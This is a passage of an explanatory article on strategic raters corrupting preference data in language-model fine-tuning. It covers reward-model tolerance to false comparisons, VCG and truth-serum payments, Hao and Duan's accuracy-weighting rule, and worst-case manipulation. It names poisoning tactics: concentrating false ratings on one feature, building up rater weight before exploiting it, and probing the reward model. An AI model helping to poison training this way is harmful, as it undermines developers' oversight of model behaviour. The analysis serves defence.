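*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how many false comparisons training can tolerate. In experiments with reward models of different sizes, between a sixth and a third of the comparisons had to be corrupted before the reward signal halved. This suggests that training can tolerate some scattered errors, but a strategic rater would concentrate false answers on one feature. Reward models are usually tested by how often they pick the same answer as people. That rate hardly changed as the corruption increased, so a developer who relied on it could miss the problem. At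 50% corruption, using the reward model to pick the best of several answers was no better than picking at random.

### Paying raters to be honest

Developers could also pay raters in a way that makes honesty profitable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several such schemes, including a family based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which charges people for the loss their reports cause others. In the earlier three-rater example, Rater 1 gained three points of utility by lying, and the other two lost six between them. Under a VCG rule, Rater 1 would pay the equivalent of six points, so the lie wouldn't be worth it. The rule requires a way to convert utility into money, and raters who are willing to pay.

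The Bayesian truth serum is designed for questions whose answers the developer can't check. Raters give their own answer and predict what share of the others will give each answer, and they earn more for answers that prove more common than the panel predicted. If raters expect 2% of the panel to report a hazard and 10% do, those who reported it are paid well.

Payments like these have to outweigh whatever else a rater stands to gain. A small bonus for honesty probably won't sway an employee whose much larger bonus depends on the product's release.

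### Learning which raters are accurate

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence as the reward instead of money. In each round, raters report how likely it is that one answer is better than another, and the developer takes a weighted average. Later the developer learns which answer really was better, records this as 1 or 0, and updates each rater's weight:

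new weight = old weight × (1 − α × (report − outcome)²)

The constant α controls how quickly inaccurate raters lose influence. A rater who thinks the first answer has a 60% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6, 0.28 from reporting 0.8 and 0.4 from reporting 1. The rater therefore keeps the most weight by reporting honestly.

Other reasonable-looking rules don't have this property. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives the example of a rule that sets the weight at 1 for an error of up to 0.2, 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and 0 for anything larger. Under this rule, the same rater expects a weight of 0.3 from honestly reporting 0.6, but 0.6 from reporting 0.8. The paper also shows that if the developer estimates accuracy from agreement among raters, strategic raters can gain weight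 by siding with the majority.

With Hao and Duan's own rule, the panel's squared error eventually gets close to that of the most accurate rater. Over T rounds with N raters, the total gap is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). With ten raters, this allows an average gap of 0.32 per round after 100 rounds. Always reporting 50% would give a squared error of 0.25, so the guarantee isn't useful yet. After 10,000 rounds the allowed gap falls to 0.03, but Hao and Duan suggest weekly rounds, and 10,000 weeks is about 192 years. Actual results may be much better than the guarantee. In their 2024 simulation with artificial raters, the average gap shrank towards zero, but it didn't with plain averaging or the median. The 2026 paper also reports gains on real datasets.

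The method needs outcomes the developer can check. The 2026 paper uses traffic reports as an example, because road sensors later show whether a route was congested. Developers can rarely check safety ratings this way, although reference outputs with confirmed dangers could allow some checks.

Hao and Duan also assume that raters want as much influence as possible over time. Kleine Buening and colleagues think it more realistic that raters care about how the trained model behaves. An employee could rate honestly for months to build up weight and then use it to protect one product.

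### Worst cases and averages

The theorem about strategyproof training and Smith's regret results can both be true. Smith's figures are averages over randomly generated elections in which strategic voters follow a fixed rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. If a method lost all the available utility with one panel in a thousand and none with the others, its average loss would be 0.1%, but its worst-case loss would be 100%.

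The two results also concern different methods. The k-fold loss applies to methods that leave raters no incentive to lie, and range voting isn't one of them. The example with bullet points is more relevant to range voting because it shows how a method that adds up strengths of preference can fail. But that failure requires honest raters who don't use the full strength available to them, and Smith's simulated voters always use it.

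Averages over random cases are less reassuring if someone is looking for the worst case. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. To succeed, the eleventh rater needed to know that bullet points would separate the two answers and that the other ten raters had only mild preferences. A contractor who sees a few dozen comparisons probably couldn't work this out, but an employee with access to the reward model could test features until one worked.
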